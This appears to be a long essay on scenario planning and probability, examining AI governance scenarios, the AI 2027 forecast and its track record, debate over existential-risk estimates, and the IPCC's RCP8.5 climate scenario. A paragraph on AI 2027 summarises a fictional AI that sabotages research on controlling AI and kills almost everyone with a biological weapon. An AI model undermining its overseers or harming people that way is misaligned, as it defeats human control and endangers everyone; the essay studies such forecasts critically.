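Leaving this future out also biases the decision about open models that the scenarios are supposed to inform. Suppose a ban on the most powerful open models would save a country 100 million on balance if people misused them on a large scale, but cost it 40 million in lost benefits if they didn't. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance of large-scale misuse is above 40/140, or about 29%. Officials who read only about the misuse won't see the benefits that a ban could lose.

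Licensed Utopia and The Cognitive Revolution are both fairly hopeful, and in A Bright Winter cheap open-source AI benefits many people. But the open models in that ending are mostly older or smaller versions, and AI has stopped improving much. The set has no future where the most powerful models are open and their benefits clearly outweigh the harm.

The institute also promotes policies of its own. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its work as proposing solutions and advocating for them, and names a European AI research organisation modelled on the physics laboratory CERN as one of its main causes. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan for this organisation six months before the scenarios came out, and Daan Juijn worked on both the plan and the scenarios. In the Diplomacy scenario, the EU creates a "CERN for AI", which oversees research on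 safety and security.

This does not prove that the institute chose its scenarios to promote its proposal. The president of the European Commission had raised the idea in 2024, so a writer with no stake in it might have included it too. It also appears before the story divides, so it exists even in the ending where cooperation fails. But people who believe in a policy will naturally see futures where it matters as more relevant, even if they don't intend to promote it. Planners who select by probability can be biased too, but others can later compare their estimates with what happened, which they can't do with judgments of relevance.

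### From relevant to likely

Readers easily take a small set of scenarios as the range of likely futures, and the Centre for Future Generations encouraged this. Its main page for the scenarios, *The future of AI*, says that the institute chose them "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought and support planning. Yet one of the page's five takeaways is that AI scenarios without disruption are unlikely, and the press release was titled *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*.

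The scenarios can't support either statement. *The closing window for AI governance* notes that rapid transformation occurs in all of them, whatever they assume about AI's capabilities. But the researchers chose parameters that could change major decisions, and a future where little changes gives governments few major decisions to make. The transformation in every scenario is therefore partly a result of how they chose the scenarios.

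Disruption may still be likely. The institute also offers evidence that doesn't depend on the scenarios, such as companies replacing contractors with AI and strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. This evidence is a reasonable basis for calling business as usual unlikely, but not "impossible". In A Bright Winter, most people regard AI as just another tool by 2029, which is not far from business as usual.

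A scenario chosen for its policy relevance can also become outdated. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026. That did not happen, so the scenario needs the same kind of rewriting as the OECD's Progress Stalls class.

### Outside experts and a published method

To limit its own bias, the institute consulted experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people directly affiliated with the industry. It says it consulted 20 experts, but its list names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows.

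The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some expert reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was just as conceivable. The institute therefore added a second ending, Multipolar World, which has quite different implications for policy. This is good evidence that outsiders can correct a scenario.

It is weaker evidence that they can correct the selection. The experts first saw a draft in September 2024, after the researchers had chosen the parameters and struck out combinations. They could point out missing futures, but the institute gives no example of a reviewer restoring an excluded one. Many of them also came from the same small field. Hobbs and Docherty wrote the OECD's scenarios, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which published its own scenario, AI 2027, in the same year. None of the experts is listed as working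 for an employment ministry or a trade union, whose staff might have asked for job losses to be a core parameter. (The institute acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented, and that contributors do not necessarily endorse the scenarios.)

Publishing the method is probably the better safeguard, because it lets outsiders find problems that the experts missed or had no chance to see. Readers can check the definitions, notice that the open-weight pair seems to be reversed and ask what happened to a Chinese lead. Few organisations that write scenarios reveal this much. But readers can check only the four exclusions the institute published, and can't trace how the remaining combinations became ten stories. A full list of exclusions, with reasons, would let a ministry with different priorities restore the futures the institute removed only on grounds of relevance.

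## AI 2027: a detailed story offered as a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the experts whom the Centre for Future Generations consulted, had published their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells a story of AI from 2025 to 2030, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. They chose most of its contents by asking what was likely rather than what would be useful to policymakers. They wrote it at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.

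In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027. China then steals its model. OpenBrain's AI speeds up its own development so much that, about a year later, it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research on how to control AI, somebody leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design, and people survive.

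### What kind of best guess

The introduction calls the story both a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Both can be true, but a best guess could be the most likely path, a middle case or just one the writers found believable. Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, asked Lifland which of these they had meant. Lifland answered that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the largest questions, such as whether the AI's goals would match its developers' and how far the government would get involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

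The date was a best guess in the narrower sense that it was the single most likely year, or mode. Suppose a forecaster gives the arrival of some kind of AI a 5% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029.

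Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing, but had moved to 2028 by publication. At the launch, co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

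In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* described how two of the authors' median forecasts had changed for when AI would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (work on the first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
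| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The post was a reply to newspapers that had reported that the authors were retreating from their forecast. Several had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was, and some had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. The authors had stated their uncertainty several times, but they admit that they hadn't reported their medians very prominently. They had also put a year in the title, which is the part of the scenario that readers are most likely to remember.

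In April 2026, both medians in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted back towards earlier dates by about a year and a half, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI so good at research that it would rather rely on that AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past.

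Forecasters ought to change their probabilities when the evidence changes, and these authors did so publicly, in both directions. Lifland told Filan that moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they stayed in 2027 while the lead author's median moved to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back. A government that adopted the story as its planning forecast in 2025 would also have needed to follow the authors' blog to keep up with the changes.

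### Marks for the story so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's first nine months with events. They estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It also forecast annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the unquantified predictions to be on schedule.

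The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they thought this a worse measure. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data centres, while the speed AI added to AI research was only 17% of what the story had predicted by then. The graders replied that the leading companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss, had since risen above the prediction.

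By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% of the story's. Some of that increase may be due to dropping the mid-2025 test scores from the list, since they included one of the clearest misses. The project also reported an error that adjusting the pace would not fix. In the story, the Chinese government gathers the country's AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, but as far as the project could tell, this had not happened. Then in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance.

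A measure of pace counts a prediction that has not come true as late, so the story can be slow or fast but hardly ever wrong. The Chinese episode is a better test because it either happened on time or it didn't. Still, readers can argue about any of this only because AI 2027 gives figures and dates. Nobody could compute a pace for the OECD's four classes, which lack them.

In August 2021, Kokotajlo had published a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described each year from 2022 to 2026. Its apparent success is a large part of why people took AI 2027 seriously. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the first three years.

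| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 19 predictions right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The story correctly predicted that models would earn back their training costs within about a year, at a time when few people had ever talked to a chatbot. It wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease and enthusiasm for AI would fade in 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

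The record is still impressive. But people singled out Kokotajlo's story after it had done well, and nobody has gathered other people's AI stories from 2021 to see how many failed. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He also conceded that he had been basically wrong about AI propaganda, which he had expected to split Americans into separate internets. AI 2027 attempts something harder, predicting superhuman AI, which it calls an "impossible task" and compares to predicting a third world war.

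### What detail does to judgment

Even a story with a good record is almost certainly false as a whole. Alexander's estimates are one in five for the story's speed and 15% for the AI's goals. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 3%, and adding the theft, the leaked memo, the vote and the biological weapon lowers it further. The authors know the conjunction rule and accept this, but their readers may find the whole story more convincing with each added detail.

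Tversky and Kahneman tested professionals for this error at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. They asked one group of the 115 participants, most of them working analysts, to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean, which a few very high answers distort less than an ordinary average, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. As a group, the forecasters broke the conjunction rule by rating the longer version more than three times as likely as the shorter one.

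No forecaster gave contradictory estimates, because each saw only one version. Perhaps those who read about the suspension alone didn't think of an invasion of Poland, and the longer version alerted the others to a real danger. If so, the lower estimate was the worse one, and the story improved people's judgment. We can't tell from the experiment which group was closer to the truth. A defender of scenarios can therefore argue that a story helps by suggesting a plausible cause of an event, but this applies only to the first such cause. Once readers have thought of an invasion, further details such as the name of the general leading it should not make them more confident.

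The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a related effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In his studies, specialists gave probabilities for different futures of Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and of Japan. They then imagined in detail how each future could come about. This raised their probabilities for so many of the futures that the figures for mutually exclusive ones added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, presumably because they could think of a way for almost any future to happen. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters.

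An expert who has rated a full set of rival futures can notice that the probabilities add up to more than 100% and scale them down. AI 2027 has one main story with two endings, so its reader has no such total to check. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the danger in a footnote to its October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which says that describing a scenario in painstaking detail can lead its writer to overestimate its likelihood. Alexander, a popular blogger, also rewrote several drafts of AI 2027 to make the story as gripping as possible. Lifland thinks it a strength of the form that it makes the subject feel more real than an abstract argument would. That may be so, but the same feeling probably caused the error in Istanbul.

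### The likeliest story of its kind

AI 2027's first defence is that a story can be improbable and still be more likely than any other story as detailed. If there are a thousand equally detailed stories about the next five years, the most likely might have a half-percent chance and the rest much less. Every detailed account of the future is improbable, including one in which nothing much happens. This is correct, so showing that the scenario is improbable by multiplying the probabilities of its steps does not refute it.

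It is much harder to know whether a story is the most likely one. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then later scrapped the result and did it again. Suppose a rivalry has a 60% chance of leading to a race and a 40% chance of leading to a treaty, and that a race could unfold in ten equally likely ways but a treaty in only one. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will choose the race and finish with a story that has a 6% chance, even though the treaty story has a 40% chance.

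Lifland also argues that picking the most likely step every time makes a story too calm. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the writer will leave it out every month, although the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few surprises, but including more would have given critics specific and very improbable events to mock. The team had some protection against both problems, because about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, informed the story and more than 100 people commented on it.

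The second defence is that writing a scenario can be useful even if the scenario is unlikely. Kokotajlo told Collier that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few precise claims, but that writing one out can change the writer's mind. A future that seemed crazy may turn out to need only sensible steps, or one that seemed reasonable may have plot holes that nobody can fix. When working on the happier ending, for example, the authors tried for some time to write a version in which the company slows down for much longer than a few months and so has a robust chance of making its AI safe. They could not find political events that would allow this and still seemed realistic, and Lifland acknowledges that the ending they published relies on luck.

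### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this experience into a test. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. The essay lists six weaknesses this can expose: empty slogans, bad analogies, consequences nobody has thought through, optimistic assumptions, inconsistencies, and policies that miss the main problem. When the authors wrote an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development, they noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do first.

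One of their examples is close to the labour ministry's retraining scheme. Past machines displaced workers who then moved into new jobs, so officials may assume that retraining will work again. Suppose they write a story about a clerk who loses her job in 2028 and spends a year learning data analysis, but by the time she finishes, AI does that too. The officials could then improve the scheme, without estimating any probabilities, by offering courses in care work or electrical installation, where AI might take longer to compete.

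But they have not yet learned whether to fund it. The clerk's story assumes very capable AI, and if progress is slower, the data course may serve her well. The essay warns that passing the test doesn't make a policy good, and that perhaps the biggest risk of the method is focusing too much on one scenario. It recommends policies that would work in many other plausible worlds. It also suggests that anyone with a modest proposal find a story in which it matters, then ask how likely that story is and how far they had to bend events to produce it. So the exercise starts with usefulness and returns to probability before anybody spends money. The group's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, applies the method to the group's own recommendation, which Lawfare describes as a path to delaying superintelligence.

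### Weights on a few broad classes

A forecaster can give probabilities without writing a story. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), written for European decision-makers, divides the next 36 months into three projections that differ only in how fast AI improves. It assigns a probability of 5% to a plateau, 50% to a continuation of the recent pace, and 45% to an acceleration. It can do this because the projections are mutually exclusive and cover every case. The OECD chose not to assign probabilities to its own four scenarios.

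The institute attaches the weights to 33 proposed measures. It considers 20 of them worth taking whatever happens, including a platform for retraining workers. Eight apply unless AI reaches a plateau, so it labels them 95%. Five apply only if progress accelerates, including plans for a sudden mass displacement of workers, which it labels 45%. The labour ministry would find this more helpful than three unweighted futures. But whether a measure is worth taking also depends on its cost and how much it would save. If a displacement plan cost 10 million and would save 50 million in an acceleration and nothing otherwise, its break-even probability would be 20%, so it would be worth funding at 45% or at 25%. At a cost of 30 million, it would not be worth funding even at 45%.

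Scoring the weights will be difficult because one result can't separate skill from luck. A common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. The institute will score 0.46 if the recent pace continues, 0.56 if progress accelerates and 1.36 if it reaches a plateau. Somebody who knew nothing and gave each class a third would score 0.67 in every case, so the institute will do better than that unless progress reaches a plateau.

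Someone will also have to decide which class occurred. The institute describes the classes in words, such as "steady" or "compounding" gains, and expects one of them to fit best. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every few months, one judge could say the recent pace has continued and another could say progress has accelerated. With 95% of the weight on those two classes, the whole score could depend on that choice.

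### Panels that ask about separate events

Forecasting panels avoid the problem of vague classes by asking about events defined precisely enough for a stranger to check. At a workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, about 20 people estimated the probabilities of AI policies and of joint steps by leading companies. On average, only five or six of them answered each question, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the median forecasts as fully authoritative.

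Separate questions leave out how events are connected. Suppose a panel gives a 5% chance that the labour ministry loses the foreign model behind its benefit payments, and a 30% chance of mass lay-offs. The chance of both could be anything from zero to 5%. If the two are unrelated, it is 1.5%. If the same trade war would cause both, it could be close to 5%, and the ministry would face a surge in claims just when it could not process them. A story makes officials think about that link. The panel can then estimate how likely mass lay-offs would be if the ministry lost the model.

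Scores become informative when there are enough precise questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. AI 2027 also overestimated progress on most of its measures, at least until November, whereas most groups underestimated it.

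A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition is not met. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had not been clear about this condition before, and had made different assumptions. Stating it makes their forecasts clearer, but if governments slow AI down next year, as Lifland and colleagues urge them to, nobody will find out whether the forecast for 2027 was right.

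### Whether the odds of catastrophe can guide policy

Scores help least with the most serious question, which is whether AI will destroy humanity. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, the first gave the actual outcome a probability only 1.1 times as high (0.99/0.90). Over thirty independent questions with the same forecasts and result, that ratio would grow to about 17, which would clearly favour the first forecaster. But nobody would be left to score the forecasts if AI did destroy humanity, and there won't be thirty independent chances for it to happen.

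In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI rest on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but for extinction by AI there are no similar past events and no comparable theory. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't prove that someone can tell a 1% risk from a much smaller one. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that such estimates are not good enough. They prefer policies that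 make sense across the whole range of estimates.

Alexander had already given a forecaster's answer to this kind of objection in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that people often have to act on one-off events, and that they can state their beliefs more clearly with a number than with "unlikely", which one listener takes to mean 30% and another 1%. He added that some people have been shown to be good at estimating the probability of events that have never happened. The workshop practitioners' objections to probability received a similar reply.

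The two sides disagree mainly about whether skill on questions that people can check carries over to those they can't. Todd's results weaken the forecasters' case, because the people with the best general records did worst on AI, even on questions that could be checked. But the results also suggest in which direction to correct the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel thought a catastrophe by 2030 much more likely if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Anyone who expected slow progress and has since seen rapid progress therefore has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, even without a record of past extinctions.

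How reliable a probability must be depends on the policy. The median expert and the median superforecaster of 2022 would both support a safety measure that is justified at any risk above 0.1%, despite their eightfold disagreement. They would disagree about a measure justified only above 1%, and no available evidence could settle which of them to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong for measures like the second, which include some of the most expensive ones. The risk at which a pause in AI development becomes justified might be well inside the disputed range, or far below it for someone who counts the loss of all future generations, so the argument is as much about how bad extinction would be as about how likely it is.

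## The high-emissions climate scenario: an extreme without a probability

Climate researchers were already arguing in 2001 about whether an unreliable probability is better than none. The people who write emissions scenarios decided not to assign probabilities, and their successors still do not. RCP8.5, the best-known extreme among these scenarios, shows the risk of leaving probabilities out. Modellers used it to study a very warm world, but many other people came to treat it as the future the world was heading for.

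### Forty scenarios, all "equally sound"

To project warming in 2100, climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit until then. That depends on population, wealth, technology and politics. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. For the report, six modelling teams turned four storylines into 40 scenarios.

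| Family | Storyline |
|---|---|
| A1 | Very rapid economic growth; poorer regions catch up; population peaks in mid-century |
| A2 | Regions go their own way; population keeps rising; growth is slower and more uneven |
| B1 | The same population as A1, but a shift to services and clean technology |
| B2 | Local solutions; population keeps rising; moderate growth |

The scenarios fell into six groups. Three belonged to the A1 family, including A1FI, which relied heavily on fossil fuels. The IPCC called all six groups "equally sound", assigned no probabilities, and described the scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts.

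"Equally sound" describes how well the teams built the scenarios, but readers can easily take it to mean "equally likely". Even that reading doesn't give the fossil-fuelled group, A1FI, a single probability, because the result depends on whether readers count groups or families. If the six groups are equally likely, A1FI has a chance of one in six, or 17%. If the four families are equally likely and the three A1 groups split their family's quarter evenly, its chance is one in twelve, or 8%.

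The IPCC used these scenarios to project between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100, whereas the top of its previous range had been 3.5°C. Without probabilities, governments could not tell whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one. In a later account of the controversy, the IPCC (2007) acknowledged that some of the combinations behind high emissions, such as rapid growth in both population and income per person, appear less likely than others.

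### The exchange in Nature

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal Nature in May 2001 that without probabilities from experts, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. People who share this view add that experts, unlike politicians guessing for themselves, can use established techniques to control the known biases in probability judgments.

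Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted scientists to research all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to measure how often each outcome occurs, and its emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make. Shell's planners had left out probabilities for similar reasons.

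Emissions are also hard to forecast because people can change their choices in response to a forecast. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call this reflexive behaviour and consider it largely intractable for prediction. If the IPCC had announced a 70% chance of very high emissions, governments might have responded by cutting emissions, making the figure wrong.

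This is a good argument against assigning a single set of probabilities to a century of politics, but a less convincing one for giving no probabilities at all. An expert can avoid much of the difficulty by estimating how likely high emissions are if governments adopt no new policies, without having to predict what governments will choose. Dessai and Hulme also saw considerable scope for combining such conditional probabilities with scenarios.

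Schneider's prediction soon came true. Two weeks after the reply by Grubler and Nakicenovic, Wigley and Raper published a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C in *Science*, assuming that 35 emissions scenarios were equally likely. Reilly and colleagues used another method and got 1.1 to 4.5°C. Both ranges end about a degree below the IPCC's maximum of 5.8°C, so their readers would have worried less about that figure than readers of the IPCC's report.

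The IPCC's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass their review. That explains why a large committee could not publish probabilities, but it doesn't show that users were better off without them.

Nakicenovic later helped to make a better argument. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) point out that officials tend to believe the expert probabilities that suit their own values and priorities, and to treat any published distribution as the true likelihood of events. If so, expert probabilities would not remove the political guesswork that worried Schneider, because officials would choose between experts instead of scenarios.

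### When a story hides other routes

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised the storylines themselves. Energy forecasters had a long record of overconfidence, and Morgan and Keith argued that detailed stories would make it worse. Tversky and Kahneman had shown that added detail makes a story seem more probable. Detail also makes it harder for people to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome.

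This second effect can mislead sceptics as well as believers. If a storyline attributes very high emissions to a boom in coal, readers who find the boom convincing may overestimate the chance of high emissions. Readers who reject it may conclude that high emissions are impossible, although other fuels or a larger population could also produce them.

In the talk *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan proposed assigning probabilities to ranges of outcomes instead of single emissions paths. An expert could, for example, estimate the chance that emissions will exceed 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, however the world gets there. Morgan also suggested starting with the decision and asking whether a better prediction would change it before predicting anything.

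### What RCP8.5 was for

In 2011 researchers published four new pathways for climate models. They named each one after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, so RCP8.5 is the "representative concentration pathway" that reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers assumed 12 billion people, slow growth in incomes, slow progress in energy technology, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its emissions were higher than those in about nine-tenths of the published scenarios without climate policy. (This was a rank among studies, and does not mean that the world had a 10% chance of emitting more.)

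Modellers wanted such a strong pathway partly because the climate varies by itself. Two model runs with the same emissions and slightly different starting conditions produce different droughts and heatwaves. Researchers average over several runs to separate the effect of emissions from this noise. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. Each run takes a lot of computing time, and the effect under RCP8.5 was large enough that modellers could detect it with only a few runs.

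Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, say they chose only a small set of scenarios because running them still takes so much computing. They also suggest giving priority to the low-emission scenarios for repeated runs, because the differences between them are harder to detect.

Researchers can also use a very warm scenario to see how models behave under conditions that milder scenarios never reach, such as those that might make an ice sheet unstable. None of these uses depends on RCP8.5 being likely.

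### How it became "business as usual"

Researchers who study the effects of climate change usually want to compare a future in which people act to limit it with one in which they don't. RCP8.5 was a convenient choice for the second because its developers had assumed no climate policy and many model runs were available. Researchers began to call it "business as usual" in their papers, which most readers understand as what will happen if people carry on as they are.

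That label implied two things the developers had not claimed. The first was that RCP8.5 was a typical future without climate policy, when it was close to the top of the range. The second was that governments would adopt no climate policies, which became less true every year.

In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They noted that the worst case would require about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Around the same time, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and Justin Ritchie, who studies energy scenarios, argued that this misuse had spread through the research literature and into the assessments that summarise it. After the 2026 scenarios replaced the old ones, Pielke emphasised in *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* that the developers of the new scenarios now called the old high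 end implausible.

The extreme scenario leads to much more warming than the current path. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. RCP8.5 led to 4.9°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and 2100. The table shows its successor, SSP5-8.5, and two scenarios from the 2026 set. The Medium scenario continues the policies governments had in place in 2025.

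| Scenario | CO2 emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | Total for 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 126 | about 7,600 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. Emissions would triple by 2100 in SSP5-8.5 and fall slightly in the Medium scenario.

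The wrong baseline can badly distort a policy decision. Suppose the damage from climate change grows with the square of the warming, and a policy would limit warming to 1.8°C. Compared with SSP5-8.5, the policy prevents 4.6² − 1.8² = 17.9 units of damage. Compared with the Medium scenario, it prevents 2.9² − 1.8² = 5.2 units. The policy may be worth its cost either way, but the extreme baseline makes it look about three and a half times as valuable.

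Using SSP5-8.5 as the baseline also exaggerates past success in reducing emissions. Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, but Hausfather attributes only 0.7°C of this to progress in reducing emissions, and the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely.

Opponents of climate policy made the reverse mistake. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, recounts that the American president responded to the scenario's retirement by posting that a UN climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The developers had not offered RCP8.5 as a forecast, so events could not prove them wrong as forecasters. But anyone who presented it as business as usual had in effect made a poor forecast.

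This history supports Schneider. The developers gave RCP8.5 no probability, and users supplied one that was far too high. A published probability might not have prevented this, because the experts in 2011 could also have misjudged how cheap solar power would become. But even a rough estimate would have made it harder to call the scenario business as usual, and the experts could have lowered the estimate as the evidence changed.

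### Other routes to a very warm world

Defenders of research on extreme warming argue, with good reason, that emissions are only part of the cause. Warming also depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In the version of the model that Hausfather used, the median sensitivity is 3°C, with a 5–95% range of 2.0 to 5.1°C. Warming can also make forests, soils and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide, so more of each year's emissions stay in the air.

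Hausfather estimates that warming has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 under the Medium scenario, and a 25% chance by 2150. Under the High scenario, the chance by 2150 is about 60%. The IAM Consortium also warns in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, even though the scenarios' highest emissions are now lower.

A study of farming or heatwaves at 4°C of warming therefore remains useful even if the coal boom assumed in RCP8.5 never happens. Dismissing the study because RCP8.5 is implausible is the mistake Morgan and Keith described, of rejecting an outcome because one way of reaching it has been ruled out.

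Still, how the world reaches a given temperature matters for some questions. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, whatever it does to the temperature. If the world reached 4°C of warming because the climate was very sensitive, the air would contain less carbon dioxide than in RCP8.5 at the same temperature, and the oceans would be less acidic. In that case, a study of coral that took its figures from RCP8.5 would exaggerate the harm from acidification. A 3% chance of 4°C by 2100 also does not justify calling such a world business as usual.

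### A test does not have to be likely

The second defence is that planners may want to know whether something would survive extreme conditions. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter to Nature, argues for looking at how well responses work across a wide range of scenarios. It favours early steps that leave room to change course later, and notes that people's choices also depend on their tolerance for risk and how long it takes to adapt.

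Suppose a harbour authority is about to replace its flood barrier. Foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall would add 4 million to the cost. Without them, the authority will have to spend an extra 200 million rebuilding the barrier if the sea rises much faster than expected. An extreme scenario reveals this weakness, but a moderate one might not.

But it can't show whether to spend the 4 million. As with the labour ministry's manual fallback, that depends on a break-even probability. If these are the only costs, the spending is worthwhile when the chance of such a rise is above 2%. Someone could roughly estimate that chance later, after the test had identified it as the one probability that mattered.

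Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, argue, as Schneider did, that scenarios need probabilities, in their case because financial firms cannot otherwise tell a remote danger from a pressing one. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* proposes a way to estimate roughly how likely the pathways are relative to one another, by comparing the emissions that fit each pathway with those in many simulated futures.

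### The new high end

In April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues described seven scenarios that will inform the next IPCC report, which is expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. The team judged the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have not followed that path.

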